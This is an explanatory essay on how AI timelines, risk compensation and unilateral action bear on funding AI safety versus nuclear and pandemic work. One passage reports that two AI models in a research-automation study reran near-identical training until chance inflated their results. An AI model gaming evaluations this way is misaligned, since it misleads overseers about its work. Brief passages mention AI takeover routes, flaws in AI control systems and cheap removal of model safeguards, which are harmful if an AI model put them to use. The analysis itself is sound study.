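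In *Near-term focus, robustness, and flow-through effects*, a researcher explains that AI timelines were one reason for looking only about 20 years ahead when comparing AI safety with alternate foods, which people could produce after a nuclear war. The researcher adds that a war might lead survivors to build AI with worse values. If so, preventing the war would have a benefit that lasts after AI arrives.

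The calculation assumes that nothing people do about other risks now will matter once AI arrives, except through its effect on AI itself. This is plausible but far from certain, even apart from the doubt about whether superintelligence would end the other risks. Campaigns for democracy and against slavery began before the Industrial Revolution had transformed most countries, and their effects outlasted it. Suppose a biosecurity agency has an even chance of surviving the AI transition and then protecting people for another ten years. That adds five years of expected protection on any timeline, so the agency would be twice as valuable on a 15-year timeline as on a 5-year one, rather than three times as valuable.

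### Why the median date is misleading

Nobody knows when AI will arrive, so a funder has to average over several dates. Suppose someone gives a 50 percent chance to 5 years, 30 percent to 15 years and 20 percent to 50 years. The chance of a nuclear conflict first is then

0.5 × 2.5% + 0.3 × 7.2% + 0.2 × 22.2% = 7.8%

More than half of this comes from the 50-year case, although it is the least likely of the three. Someone who planned only for the median wait, 5 years, would get 2.5 percent, less than a third of the correct figure. The mean wait, 17 years, gives 8.2 percent. When the yearly risk is small, exposure grows almost in proportion to the wait, so the mean is a much better guide than the median.

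The mistake is worse for programmes that take time to set up. The table shows how many years of protection four programmes would provide before AI arrives.

| Programme | AI in 5 years | AI in 15 years | AI in 50 years | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Works now, for 5 years | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Works now, until AI arrives | 5 | 15 | 50 | 17 |
| Takes 5 years to set up | 0 | 10 | 45 | 12 |
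| Takes 15 years to set up | 0 | 0 | 35 | 7 |

A funder who considered only the 5-year case would reject the last two programmes. But even the last one, which achieves nothing in 80 percent of cases, provides more protection on average than the first. Recruiting students who might one day negotiate arms treaties could be such a programme.

Real forecasts can have very long tails. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave superintelligence a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 10 percent chance of arriving after 2195. If the yearly risk of nuclear conflict is 0.5 percent, the chance of arrival after 2195 would alone contribute almost 6 percentage points to the probability of a nuclear conflict before superintelligence. His group has since forecast much shorter timelines, but a small chance of a very long wait could still account for much of that risk.

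The table uses the same risk for every year, which favours slow programmes. But AI may raise the yearly risk from engineered pandemics before superintelligence can lower it, as *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues. With the fivefold increase considered earlier, three years would carry as much risk as fifteen do at Ord's original rate. A short timeline might therefore leave the total pandemic risk unchanged but concentrate it in the next few years. Compared with the table's estimates, that would raise the value of protective equipment that people could use next year and lower the value of a vaccine programme that took fifteen years.

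### Would other work make it safer to delay AI?

Many people who expect superintelligence soon also want to delay it, which would leave more time for other disasters to happen first. If governments postponed superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, as the AI Futures Project recommends, the chance of a nuclear conflict before it arrives would rise from about 2 percent to about 7 percent at the rate used above. Supporters of the delay therefore have more reason to care about nuclear war than they would if superintelligence were going to arrive in 2030.

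*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* suggests that reducing other existential risks might let humanity safely delay superintelligence if alignment researchers needed more time. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* derives the rule behind this, which is the earlier threshold r* = λ/(k + λ). If the background hazard, λ, is lower, humanity should accept less launch risk and so wait longer. The table shows the effect for a launch risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by 5 percent of its value each year.

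| Background hazard, per year | Best wait | Survival if the launch is always after 3.6 years | Survival with the best wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3.6 years | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| 0.5% | 15.8 years | 81.8% | 84.0% |
| 0.1% | 46 years | 83.0% | 93.6% |

Cutting the hazard from 1 to 0.1 percent raises survival by less than 3 percentage points if the launch date stays the same, but by 13 points if governments use the extra safety to wait. Governments might not be able to wait 46 years, and alignment research might stop making progress long before then. If governments launched early, the work on other risks would still have some value but would lose most of the benefit in the last column.

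Reducing the nuclear threat might also make a government more willing to wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* points out that most governments care more about their own country's survival than about humanity's, so the yearly risk that matters to them is higher. At the 10 percent rate of safety progress used earlier, a government that thought its country's yearly chance of destruction had fallen from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would lower the launch risk it accepts from about 9 percent to 1 percent.

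### Does AI make other work pointless?

Some people go further and argue that AI makes almost all work on other problems worthless. Optimists expect an aligned superintelligence to solve those problems better than people could. Their argument is most convincing for problems that mainly need an invention. But an invention doesn't help until someone produces it and people are willing and able to use it.

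AI also helps both sides of a conflict. People trying to prevent pandemics can use it, but so can weapons developers. Malaria is different, because AI can help researchers develop drugs and no company profits from making the disease resistant to them. People also have to do some AI safety research before superintelligence exists so that it is aligned, although the optimistic argument would make much of today's research pointless, since a superintelligence that could solve everything else could presumably improve its own safety. They may also have to prevent a war that would make its developers reckless.

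Work on other existential risks loses value only in proportion to the risk that misaligned AI kills everyone, because the chances of surviving each risk multiply. Pessimists who expect AI to kill everyone argue that other work is pointless, but even at a 50 percent risk it keeps half its value. A high risk from AI is also not evidence that a particular AI project would reduce it.

A third argument is that AI will change the world so much that today's plans will be useless, so funders should save their money and wait. But waiting almost always brings more information. If funding stops, experts leave for other jobs and may take with them the knowledge needed to act later. Plans for AI safety could also go out of date, perhaps sooner than plans for disease surveillance, because AI technology changes faster.

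People have overestimated the effects of a new technology before. In 1951, a few years after the invention of nuclear weapons, Bertrand Russell predicted that by the end of the century humanity would probably have died out, fallen back into barbarism or united under a single world government. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy and conventional armies remained important. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will quickly replace every institution, but a weaker reason to expect AI itself to progress slowly. Most recent forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would progress.

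A more moderate claim is that AI reduces the value of other work by half or more without eliminating it. Clatterbuck, a philosopher who studies how to compare causes, doubts that any single discount is right. AI can make some problems worse or raise the stakes of present decisions, which increases the value of work on them. For example, controls on the ingredients of biological weapons prevent few attacks while most would-be attackers don't know how to make the weapons. If AI provides that knowledge, getting the ingredients could become the main obstacle, and the same controls could prevent many more attacks.

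### Should AI work still come first?

Work on other existential risks could keep all of its value and still be a worse use of money than AI safety. *Longtermists should work on AI* argues, for people who give great weight to the far future, that no other cause has such large possible benefits and harms, and that AI work would remain far more valuable even with diminishing returns. It therefore rejects a "portfolio approach" of dividing resources among several causes.

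Whether that follows depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose each doubling of spending on a cause does as much good as the last, and doubling AI spending does ten times as much good as doubling pandemic spending. The best split then gives about 91 percent of the money to AI and 9 percent to pandemics. If short timelines halved the value of pandemic work, its share would fall to about 5 percent. Returns might diminish more slowly than this, and AI should then get a larger share, but even a tenfold difference in importance does not automatically justify spending nothing on the other cause.

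Whether an individual should switch to AI work also depends on their skills. A virologist might need years to become useful in alignment research, and on a short timeline that might be all the time left before advanced AI arrives. A policy adviser with experience of both AI and arms control could switch much faster.

### Which timelines offer the best opportunities?

Short timelines might still deserve most of the attention if people could do more good in them. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and William MacAskill compare scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They use "leverage" to mean the good that a given strategy would do if a scenario happened, and they treat the scenario's probability separately.

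The leverage of work to prevent AI takeover is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of the future if there is no takeover. Preventing a takeover is worth less if a dictator or a pandemic would ruin the future anyway. Taylor and MacAskill estimate the value of a future without takeover by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on avoiding takeover and the failures in the rows above it. Each cell gives Taylor's estimate first, then MacAskill's.

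| Probability | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extreme concentration of power | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can cooperate with others | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
| Product | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.16, 0.043 |

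"Extreme concentration" means fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. Taylor's figure for 2045 is 0.14 in the published note, but her four probabilities multiply to 0.16, which doesn't change the ranking.

Both authors rate the 2035 scenario highest. In the 2027 scenario, rapid progress gives institutions little time to prevent a coup or a hasty choice of values. They think China is much more likely to gain an overwhelming advantage by 2045, and that a Chinese advantage would be more likely than an American one to leave a handful of people in control. This political judgement strongly affects the result, and the authors did not realise how important it was until they did the calculation.

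The future without a takeover is 29 percent more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one by Taylor's published figures, and 54 percent more valuable by MacAskill's. Assuming the scenarios are equally likely, someone should therefore focus on 2027 if they could reduce takeover risk by more than that percentage more in 2027 than in 2035. Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now may meet this condition. Funders may do better to focus on scenarios around 2035, because new organisations need time to grow. The effective altruism community is a major source of funding and staff for this work, and at the 10 to 25 percent yearly growth they cite for it, eight more years would multiply its resources by between two and six.

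Other work to improve the future, such as preventing AI-assisted coups, matters only if AI does not take over. Taylor and MacAskill expect AI takeover to be less likely on longer timelines, and they tentatively recommend that people doing this other work focus on timelines of ten years or more.

They put little weight on the exact numbers. They had expected longer timelines to lead to a better future, and say they could easily have ranked the shortest timeline first with a slightly different model or on another day. The 2027 scenario would have come out ahead of 2035 if Taylor had raised three of her estimates for 2027 slightly, from 76 to 83 percent, from 57 to 63 percent, and from 50 to 55 percent.

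The estimates for other catastrophes, mainly wars and engineered pandemics, suggest that short timelines reduce these risks less than the simple exposure calculation implies. Counting from January 2026, the wait for AI is about ten times as long if it arrives at the end of 2045 rather than the end of 2027, so the risk would also be roughly ten times as large if all the danger came before AI. But Taylor's estimate rises only from 3 to 5 percent, and MacAskill's from 1.5 to 4.5 percent, because both estimates cover a whole century, including catastrophes after AI arrives.

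### What if the 2027 scenario is the most likely?

The 2027 scenario looks more likely now than it did in January, mainly because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled. This estimate strongly influenced Lifland and colleagues. However, outsiders cannot check how much of the speed-up is due to AI, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

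Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the overall pace of AI research requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast, because progress also depends on computing power, which AI has not increased at the same rate. She estimates that AI may make their labour about ten times as productive. If faster research led to still faster research, a naive extrapolation would put superintelligence within a year.

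*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) found that full automation of AI R&D was still some way off. Owen and Bye gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that neither model had seen. The better result, adjusted for training speed, achieved 15 percent of the improvement reported in that paper. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance made their methods look better. This is a single task, and newer models have come out since, but it shows how AI could greatly speed up human researchers without yet being able to replace them.

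A funder has to multiply its leverage in each scenario by that scenario's probability. Suppose it gives the 2027 scenario a 50 percent chance and the 2035 scenario 30 percent. The 2027 scenario is then 1.67 times as likely, which outweighs the more valuable future that Taylor and MacAskill both expect in the 2035 scenario. The funder should therefore prioritize the 2027 scenario if its work would reduce takeover risk equally in both.

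With the same probabilities, it can be better to plan for 2035 when working on wars and pandemics. On Taylor's numbers, eliminating the other catastrophes would be worth 1.8 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one, and on MacAskill's, 3.2 times as much. Both figures are above 1.67, though Taylor's only narrowly. So even someone who thinks 2027 is the most likely date might sensibly fund pandemic defences that take until the early 2030s to build.

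### What do AI safety leaders want to fund?

In February 2026, before METR published its assessment, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed the leaders and researchers attending. The published results cover 59 people. Their median estimate was an even chance by 2033 of AGI, defined as AI that could do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent.

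The survey asked whether people working on existential risk should give each problem more or fewer resources, on a scale from −2 to +2. Work on the risk of people using AI to seize power had the highest average, at +0.78. Work on making the long-run future better averaged +0.51, and work on takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. People who expected AGI by 2032 tended to want more work on misaligned AI, and those who expected it later tended to want less, which broadly fits the argument that such work has the most leverage when time is short.

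The leaders may still consider misaligned AI important despite the negative average, because the question was about changes from current spending. Some respondents may also have assumed a fixed budget, in which more for one problem meant less for another. A critic objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and recommended essays favouring work on AI-assisted seizures of power. An organiser replied that many respondents had probably answered before reading the essays.

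Advocacy and policy came near the top when respondents chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15 percent chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of fourteen. In essays for the summit, attendees broadly agreed that AI safety lacked skilled people more than money. If they are right, moving a grant from pandemic prevention to AI safety might achieve less than moving an experienced manager.

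The survey provides little direct evidence about nuclear and pandemic work, because most of the choices concerned different problems within AI. One respondent wanted the field to put less effort into preventing AI-assisted bioterrorism, because they expected national security agencies to deal with it. Another listed biosecurity, nuclear security and information security as ways to avoid an AI takeover. A misaligned AI might try to seize power by releasing a virus or gaining control of nuclear weapons, so defences against those attacks would be valuable even if such an AI arrived next year.

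## How can one overlooked consideration make a beneficial action harmful?

A funder who has chosen a sensible cause and timeline can still do harm if nobody considered the project's largest effect. In his 2014 talk on philanthropy, Bostrom used the term "crucial consideration" for an idea or argument that would overturn people's conclusions about where to direct their efforts, not just adjust them. He gave the example of a hiker who works out exactly how much water to carry and which direction to walk, then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose. Changing direction by a few degrees would not help, because the needle could have been pointing anywhere.

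These considerations often come in series. A deliberation ladder is a series of considerations about the same goal, each of which reverses the previous conclusion. After several reversals, someone may return to their original answer, but for different reasons.

### The nanotechnology ladder

Bostrom's main example is whether to increase funding for nanotechnology. Several of the steps come from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*.

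| Step | New premise | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nanotechnology could improve medicine, manufacturing and clean energy. | Fund it |
| 2 | It could also produce new weapons of mass destruction. | Don't fund it |
| 3 | Someone will develop it anyway, and irresponsible people will do so if responsible people hold back. | Fund it |
| 4 | Responsible developers are already ahead, so more money would only leave less time to prepare. | Don't fund it |
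| 5 | Serious preparation starts only when a huge project does, and a project that starts earlier takes longer. | Fund it as fast as possible |
| 6 | Superintelligence or universal surveillance could remove the danger if it came first. | Oppose extra funding |
| 7 | Opposition would alienate scientists who could help make nanotechnology safer. | Don't oppose it |

The premise about weapons adds a harm that outweighs the benefits. If someone will develop nanotechnology anyway, that harm is just as large, but refusing to fund the technology would not prevent its development. This argument for funding works only if the money affects who develops the technology first. If responsible developers already have a secure lead, the money affects only when they develop it.

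The premise about preparation is the least obvious. Suppose a large nanotechnology project started today would take 20 years, while one started in ten years, with better general technology, would take 12. Waiting would postpone nanotechnology by only two years, but it would cut the time for serious preparation from 20 years to 12. The reversal disappears if people can start preparing before the project exists, for example with a small research programme.

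The preference for superintelligence first comes from the ordering argument discussed earlier. The last step is that, although extra funding would be harmful, a small group should not campaign against it, because the group has little influence on national budgets and might achieve more by working with the scientists on safeguards.

Bostrom saw no clear reason to think the ladder ends there. Suppose that n relevant considerations are still undiscovered, and that each has an independent probability q of reversing the sign. The present conclusion is right if the number of reversals is even, which has probability

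(1 + (1 − 2q)^n) / 2

An action that looks beneficial may still have three undiscovered considerations bearing on it. If each independently has a 10 percent chance of reversing the sign of the action's effect, the chance that the action is beneficial is 76 percent. If each has a 30 percent chance, that falls to 53 percent, which is close to a coin toss.

### Why reversals are common when the goal is the far future

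People rarely encounter such ladders in their private lives. Bostrom suggested that this is partly because billions of people have tried to live well and have learned from the results. Evolution has probably also shaped people's preferences to fit what they can achieve. Someone who tries to improve the next billion years gets no such feedback, and most of what matters to their goal is unlike anything people have experienced.

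The goal itself can also be hard to understand. For instance, a utilitarian wants to maximise total wellbeing, but if the universe is infinite, they need a way to compare infinite amounts before they can decide whether any action makes a difference. Most people don't value a billion-year life millions of times more than a hundred-year life, so remote possibilities seldom dominate their decisions.

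Bostrom's other two explanations concern the present period. Humanity may be close enough to a turning point, such as the arrival of superintelligence, to recognise some of the important factors, but too far from it to know what to do. Researchers have also only recently found some of the concepts these questions require, and are still making basic discoveries with them. If so, reversals should become rarer as the research matures, though the lack of feedback would remain.

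In one of Bostrom's examples, a secretary in Oxford's computer science department sets up a mailing list. It saves everyone a little time, but its main long-term effect might be to bring AI slightly closer. Bostrom thought the secretary might well have made the world worse in expectation.

In his list of broad goals in the same talk, Bostrom wanted slower progress in computer hardware, was unsure about economic growth, and wanted faster progress on controlling AI. Safety research is therefore a good test case, because most people would not expect it to be harmful.

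### Can a safety technique make a dangerous launch more likely?

A beneficial action could become harmful if whoever decides on the launch accepts more risk than humanity should. In the earlier example, safety improves by 10 percent a year. A government that saw a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction would accept a launch risk of about 9 percent, but humanity, which faces a yearly hazard of 0.1 percent, should accept only about 1 percent.

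Suppose the launch risk is 12 percent and a researcher publishes a technique that cuts it to 8 percent. The government now launches, although the risk is still eight times what humanity should accept. This is risk compensation, in which people respond to better protection by taking a risk they would otherwise have refused.

But publication has not necessarily done harm. Without the technique, the risk would have fallen to about 9 percent in a little under three years, and the government would have launched then. Humanity's chance of survival is 92 percent with the technique and 90.7 percent without it. In this model, no safety technique can lower that chance as long as the government's risk threshold is the only thing delaying the launch. The government never launches at a risk above 9 percent, so a better technique can only make the launch safer or allow it sooner at the same risk.

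The technique does harm only if something else had been holding the launch back. Suppose an international rule would have prevented a launch until the risk fell to 2 percent, about 18 years later, but the government breaks the rule once the risk falls to 8 percent. Humanity's chance of survival would have been 96.3 percent under the rule, so the technique lowers it by more than 4 percentage points.

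The rule might have failed even without the technique. If failure would have led to a launch at 9 percent, and we ignore the small background hazard, a technique that always destroys the rule is harmful only if the rule had more than a 1 in 7 chance of holding. If the rule had an even chance of holding, the technique is harmful only if it destroys the rule in more than a sixth of the cases where the rule would otherwise have held. These conditions are not demanding, but they concern politics, so someone who looked only at the technique could not check them.

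Some rules stay just as strict when safety research succeeds. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) compares a ceiling on the monthly chance of catastrophe with rules that fix how an AI company divides its computing power. Under the ceiling, better safety research lets the company finish sooner without exceeding the permitted monthly risk. Under a fixed division, development dates stay the same and the risk falls.

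In Gan's example, safety research must cut the hazard from the final model by a factor of about 57 to meet the ceiling. This would take at least 17 months, even if the company used all its computing power for safety research. A technique that doubled the productivity of that research would halve the minimum time. The technique isn't harmful under either kind of rule, but it could do harm if governments saw the good news about safety as a reason to abandon the rule.

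### When fear of disaster keeps rivals cautious

Companies might also slow AI development without a rule requiring it, because a disaster would ruin them too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI. A safety threshold rises at a steady speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

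In the simplest version, the hazard above the threshold is constant. The firms can then sustain a safe pace only if this hazard is at least

(1 − g)(α − β)

where α is the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and β is the rate at which they fall with its rival's. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the cutoff is 0.5. At a hazard of 0.6, both firms can keep to the safety threshold and avoid disaster altogether. If a new technique cuts the hazard to 0.4, each firm would do better by breaking away. Should both then race forever, disaster is eventually certain, so making reckless development a third less dangerous has raised the total risk from zero to one.

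This is the premise that risk compensation needs, because the firms' restraint depended on the danger. But a different kind of safety progress has the opposite effect. If researchers increase g to 0.7, so that safety keeps up with faster development, the cutoff falls to 0.3 and the firms can sustain a safe pace even at a hazard of 0.4. Making accidents less deadly might therefore encourage a race, while helping safety research keep pace with capabilities discourages it.

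The example shows that the effect is possible but not that it is common. Racing is also an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.6, so the firms might never have shown restraint. In the model, the firms also know the hazard exactly, whereas real companies disagree widely about it.

Greater transparency can have a similar effect. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), stopping is permanent, and firms learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped. Each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational enough to stop at all. With faster detection, a firm loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first, so at intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop early. That equilibrium returns once detection is fast enough. A small improvement in transparency could therefore be harmful even if a large one would be good.

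*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) similarly finds that weak safety standards can backfire if they apply only to the companies that adapt general-purpose AI for particular uses. Suitable standards for both those companies and the makers of the underlying AI improve safety and performance. In both cases, evidence that a policy works at full strength would not show that a partial version helps.

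### The argument that safer AI fails at a worse time

Safety research could also harm humanity by changing which companies lead. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* argues that without regulation, cautious companies adopt new safety measures and slow down, while reckless ones ignore the measures and take the lead. The argument depends on the measures taking substantial time or money to adopt, since otherwise cautious companies would lose little of their lead. A law requiring every company to adopt them would remove the advantage of ignoring them.

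Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, make a broader argument with the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. Giving her chalk helps her climb higher, so she falls from a greater height. The philosophers apply the same reasoning to AI:

- a safety failure will occur
- the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome
- safety measures make AI more powerful, in expectation, by the time of that failure
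- people should not do things that they expect to make the outcome worse

These premises imply that people should not make AI safer. The philosophers present this as a puzzle because the conclusion is hard to believe but each premise is somewhat plausible. They define a failure as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people, which is far less severe than an existential catastrophe.

One reply is that safety might improve quickly enough to prevent the failure. Cappelen and his co-authors doubt this because safety measures depend on fallible people and doing damage requires much less precision than preventing it. Another reply is that people could limit the damage when AI fails. This faces the same obstacles, though some measures could both prevent failures and limit the damage, just as handholds on a cliff both prevent falls and slow them.

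A further reply is that people would learn from the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every later climb worse too. But this assumes that nobody learns from one climb to the next, which is the point in dispute. They do concede a related point, that reducing total harm is different from making the first disaster as small as possible. In their example, a terrorist plans to attack a village, a town and a city. Saving the village makes the first attack larger but reduces the total harm.

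The argument therefore gives reason to suspect certain AI safety measures, but not to conclude that AI safety is harmful in general. The suspect measures include ones that suppress small, visible failures without making large ones less likely. If the small failures would have led companies to stop, suppressing them could increase the total risk.

### Does safety work speed up AI too much?

Safety measures that cost little or improve products don't help reckless companies take the lead, but they could speed everyone up. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) called such side effects "capabilities externalities". It warned that work that improved a safety score might not make AI safer overall if it also made AI more capable, and recommended that researchers report both effects.

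*When is AI safety research harmful?* points out that making AI safer can be hard to separate from making it more capable. An AI that understands what people want is both safer and more useful. To learn human preferences from examples, it may need a very good model of human psychology, which would help it with many other tasks.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the overlap between safety and capability. They combined chat models' scores on 12 tests of general ability into a single capability score, then compared it with the models' scores on safety tests. MT-Bench, which many researchers used as a test of alignment with human preferences, had a 79 percent correlation with the capability score, higher than the 67.5 percent average correlation among the capability tests themselves.

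This is good evidence that a company could improve some so-called safety scores just by training a larger model. It doesn't show that safety research makes models more capable, because capability research could explain the whole correlation by improving both scores. The models are also more than two years old.

The more recent paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reports that AI agents in Anthropic's experiment reduced ten alignment failures while largely preserving the models' general capability. The trained models therefore need not have been a source of capability spillovers, but the agents might be, since an AI that can design and run alignment experiments may also be able to do capability research.

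*Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* examines proposals to make AI better at the skills that alignment research needs, such as philosophical and conceptual reasoning. The post argues that AI research in general needs the same skills, because models struggle with unclear concepts and with tasks that have no checkable answer. It also expresses doubt that more skill would solve the main problem, which may be whether people can trust an AI's work on alignment.

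A supporter of the proposals replied that Claude Opus 5.5 is much more helpful with empirical alignment work than Opus 4.1, and that ordinary training could produce similar gains in conceptual work. The supporter had heard from capability researchers that training on one kind of task usually doesn't transfer far, except at very large scale. For example, a few people could teach a model to speak Ainu, a rare language, without making it much better at debating ethics in English. The post's best counterexample is the prompt "let's think step by step", a simple technique that improved reasoning on many kinds of problem.

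The supporter also argued that outsiders can add little to the development of AI that can do AI research, because AI companies already work so hard on it. By that argument, the most worrying side effects would be on abilities that companies are not trying to improve but that would help an AI seize power, such as finding flaws in the systems that keep AI under control. Improving these abilities could be harmful even if it did not make superintelligence arrive sooner.

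A rough calculation supports the view that safety research has a small average effect on the speed of AI progress. Suppose safety researchers are a tenth of all AI researchers, and each speeds up capabilities a tenth as much as someone who works on them directly. Progress would then be about 1 percent faster, and a launch ten years away would come about five weeks sooner. If the launch risk at that time would be 20 percent and falling by 5 percent of its value a year, launching five weeks sooner would raise the risk by about 0.1 percentage points. All safety research together would have to reduce the risk by only that much to offset its effect on speed. But a particular project's effect could be far from the average, and one general technique could speed up progress more than all other safety research combined.

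Nielsen (2025) raises a more fundamental objection in *ASI existential risk*. He thinks the main danger is that superintelligence would give people the power to discover cheap and extremely destructive technologies, whether or not the AI itself escapes control. In his view, much alignment work hastens that power without making the world less vulnerable to it. Developers can build a model that refuses to help with a biological weapon, but others can remove the safeguards. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that retraining an open model to be far more helpful with making pandemic viruses cost only a few hundred dollars.

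His objection is strongest for work that makes AI more useful and more widely available. It is weaker for research that lets people detect dangerous models or keep them secure, and defences such as screening DNA orders would help against misuse of any model. The reverse effect, of capability progress on safety, is also unresolved. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* sets out two hypotheses with different predictions. If safety research depends on the latest models, its advances should cluster around their releases. If it doesn't, researchers could slow capabilities without losing much safety progress.

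### An uncertain sign is not a negative expected value

An action whose sign is uncertain (it could turn out to help or harm) can still be a good bet, because its expected value also depends on how large each possible effect is.

Suppose the known effects of an action add up to +1, in some unit such as percentage points of survival. Its unknown effects follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3, so about two times in three they lie between −3 and +3. The action does harm when the unknown effects are below −1, which happens 37 percent of the time. Its average value is still +1. The average loss when it does harm is about 2.1, and the average gain when it helps is about 2.8.

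With a standard deviation of 30, the chance of harm would rise to almost 49 percent, but the expected value would not change. Someone who refused every action with a large chance of doing harm would therefore reject many good bets, and could also accept bad ones. For example, an action with a 90 percent chance of gaining 1 and a 10 percent chance of losing 20 will probably help, but its expected value is −1.1.

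The example depends on the assumption that the unknown effects average zero. That may be reasonable if people have looked equally hard for benefits and harms, and have no other reason to expect the remaining effects to point in one direction, but the search is often uneven. If a project has 10 units of benefit and 10 of harm, and its supporters have found 80 percent of the benefits but only 40 percent of the harms, the known effects are +8 and −4, which total +4. The unknown effects are +2 and −6, which total −4, so the project's net effect is zero.

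The direction of the bias depends on who is searching. A regulator who will be blamed for accidents but not for missed benefits might find most of the harms and few of the benefits, which would make a good project look harmful. Some technologies may also have unknown effects that tend to be harmful, however fairly people search. Cappelen and his co-authors argue that damage requires less precision than protection, which is a reason to expect very powerful AI to be one of these technologies.

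In other cases, the known effects are evidence about the unknown ones. If a secret military programme has already had two unexpected accidents, a third is more likely, so it would be a mistake to assume that undiscovered effects balance out. More research could help if it looks for new kinds of effect rather than only refining estimates of the known ones.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even unbiased estimates can lead to harmful actions when several people can act independently. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, model N people who all want to benefit the world. Each estimates an action's true value, V, with a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one of them acts is

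1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose the action's true value is −1 and the errors in people's estimates are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would wrongly go ahead 16 percent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent, and with ten it is 82 percent. Each person's estimate is right on average, but the most optimistic estimate determines whether the action happens. In the earlier example, a funder whose calculation gives +1 should therefore ask whether others have considered the same action and declined.

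Bostrom and colleagues also calculated how cautious people should be when they know they are in this situation. They assumed that the true values of actions are spread around zero with the same standard deviation as the errors in people's estimates. With two people, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, only on an estimate above 1. People in even a small group should therefore be much more cautious than someone acting alone.

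One example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported at most about two dozen rabbits to Australia in 1859 and expected them to do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits before him, but one introduction was enough, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. Similarly, if several companies could launch a superintelligence, the first to do so is likely to be one that has underestimated the risk, even if the companies' estimates are accurate on average.

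The curse can also prevent good actions. When every member of a group has a veto, the member with the most pessimistic estimate decides whether the group acts. A treaty that all the nuclear powers must ratify could fail because one government wrongly thinks it is harmful, even if no government is acting selfishly.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that people often treat the curse as a flaw that affects anyone who can act alone. Bostrom and his co-authors agree that fully rational people would avoid it, since they would ask what their estimate implies if everyone else has decided not to act. But to do this they need to know roughly how many others there are and how independent their judgements are, and a company with secretive rivals may not know either.

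*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action in general. Its conclusion is plausible where most proposals are good and mistakes do little harm, because having many independent actors makes it likely that someone will try a good idea. It is much less plausible for irreversible actions that could kill everyone, since one mistake could outweigh any number of successes.

### Is preventing extinction always good?

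Someone could correctly estimate every effect of an action on extinction risk and still be wrong to make reducing that risk the goal. Existential risk includes a future of permanent misery as well as extinction, but many projects reduce only the risk of extinction. Deflecting an asteroid, for instance, preserves the chance of a terrible future as well as a very good one.

Let q be the probability that humanity's future is terrible if it survives, and let b be how bad that future is compared with how good a good one would be. If extinction counts as zero and there are only these two possibilities, preventing it improves the expected value of the long-term future when

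1 − q > q × b

For this to fail, the terrible future has to be more than nine times as bad as the good one is good if q is 10 percent, and more than 99 times as bad if q is 1 percent.

Bostrom recommends, as a rule of thumb, maximising the probability of an outcome without an existential catastrophe. He allows an exception if there were a large risk of a "hell scenario", when it might be better to accept slightly more existential risk to make that scenario less likely. Suppose a policy raised the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point and lowered the risk of a hell scenario by 0.2 points. A good future would become 0.8 points less likely, so the policy would improve the expected value only if the hell scenario were more than four times as bad as the good future is good.

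Pessimists can point out that people have often used new wealth and technology in ways that cause great suffering to those with little power, as in factory farming. A civilisation that spread through space could repeat this on a much larger scale. Bostrom suggested that processes inside future AI systems might have moral status, and that there could be so many of them that their welfare would matter more than everyone else's. Some moral views also give more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, and the most extreme hold that no amount of happiness could compensate for the worst suffering.

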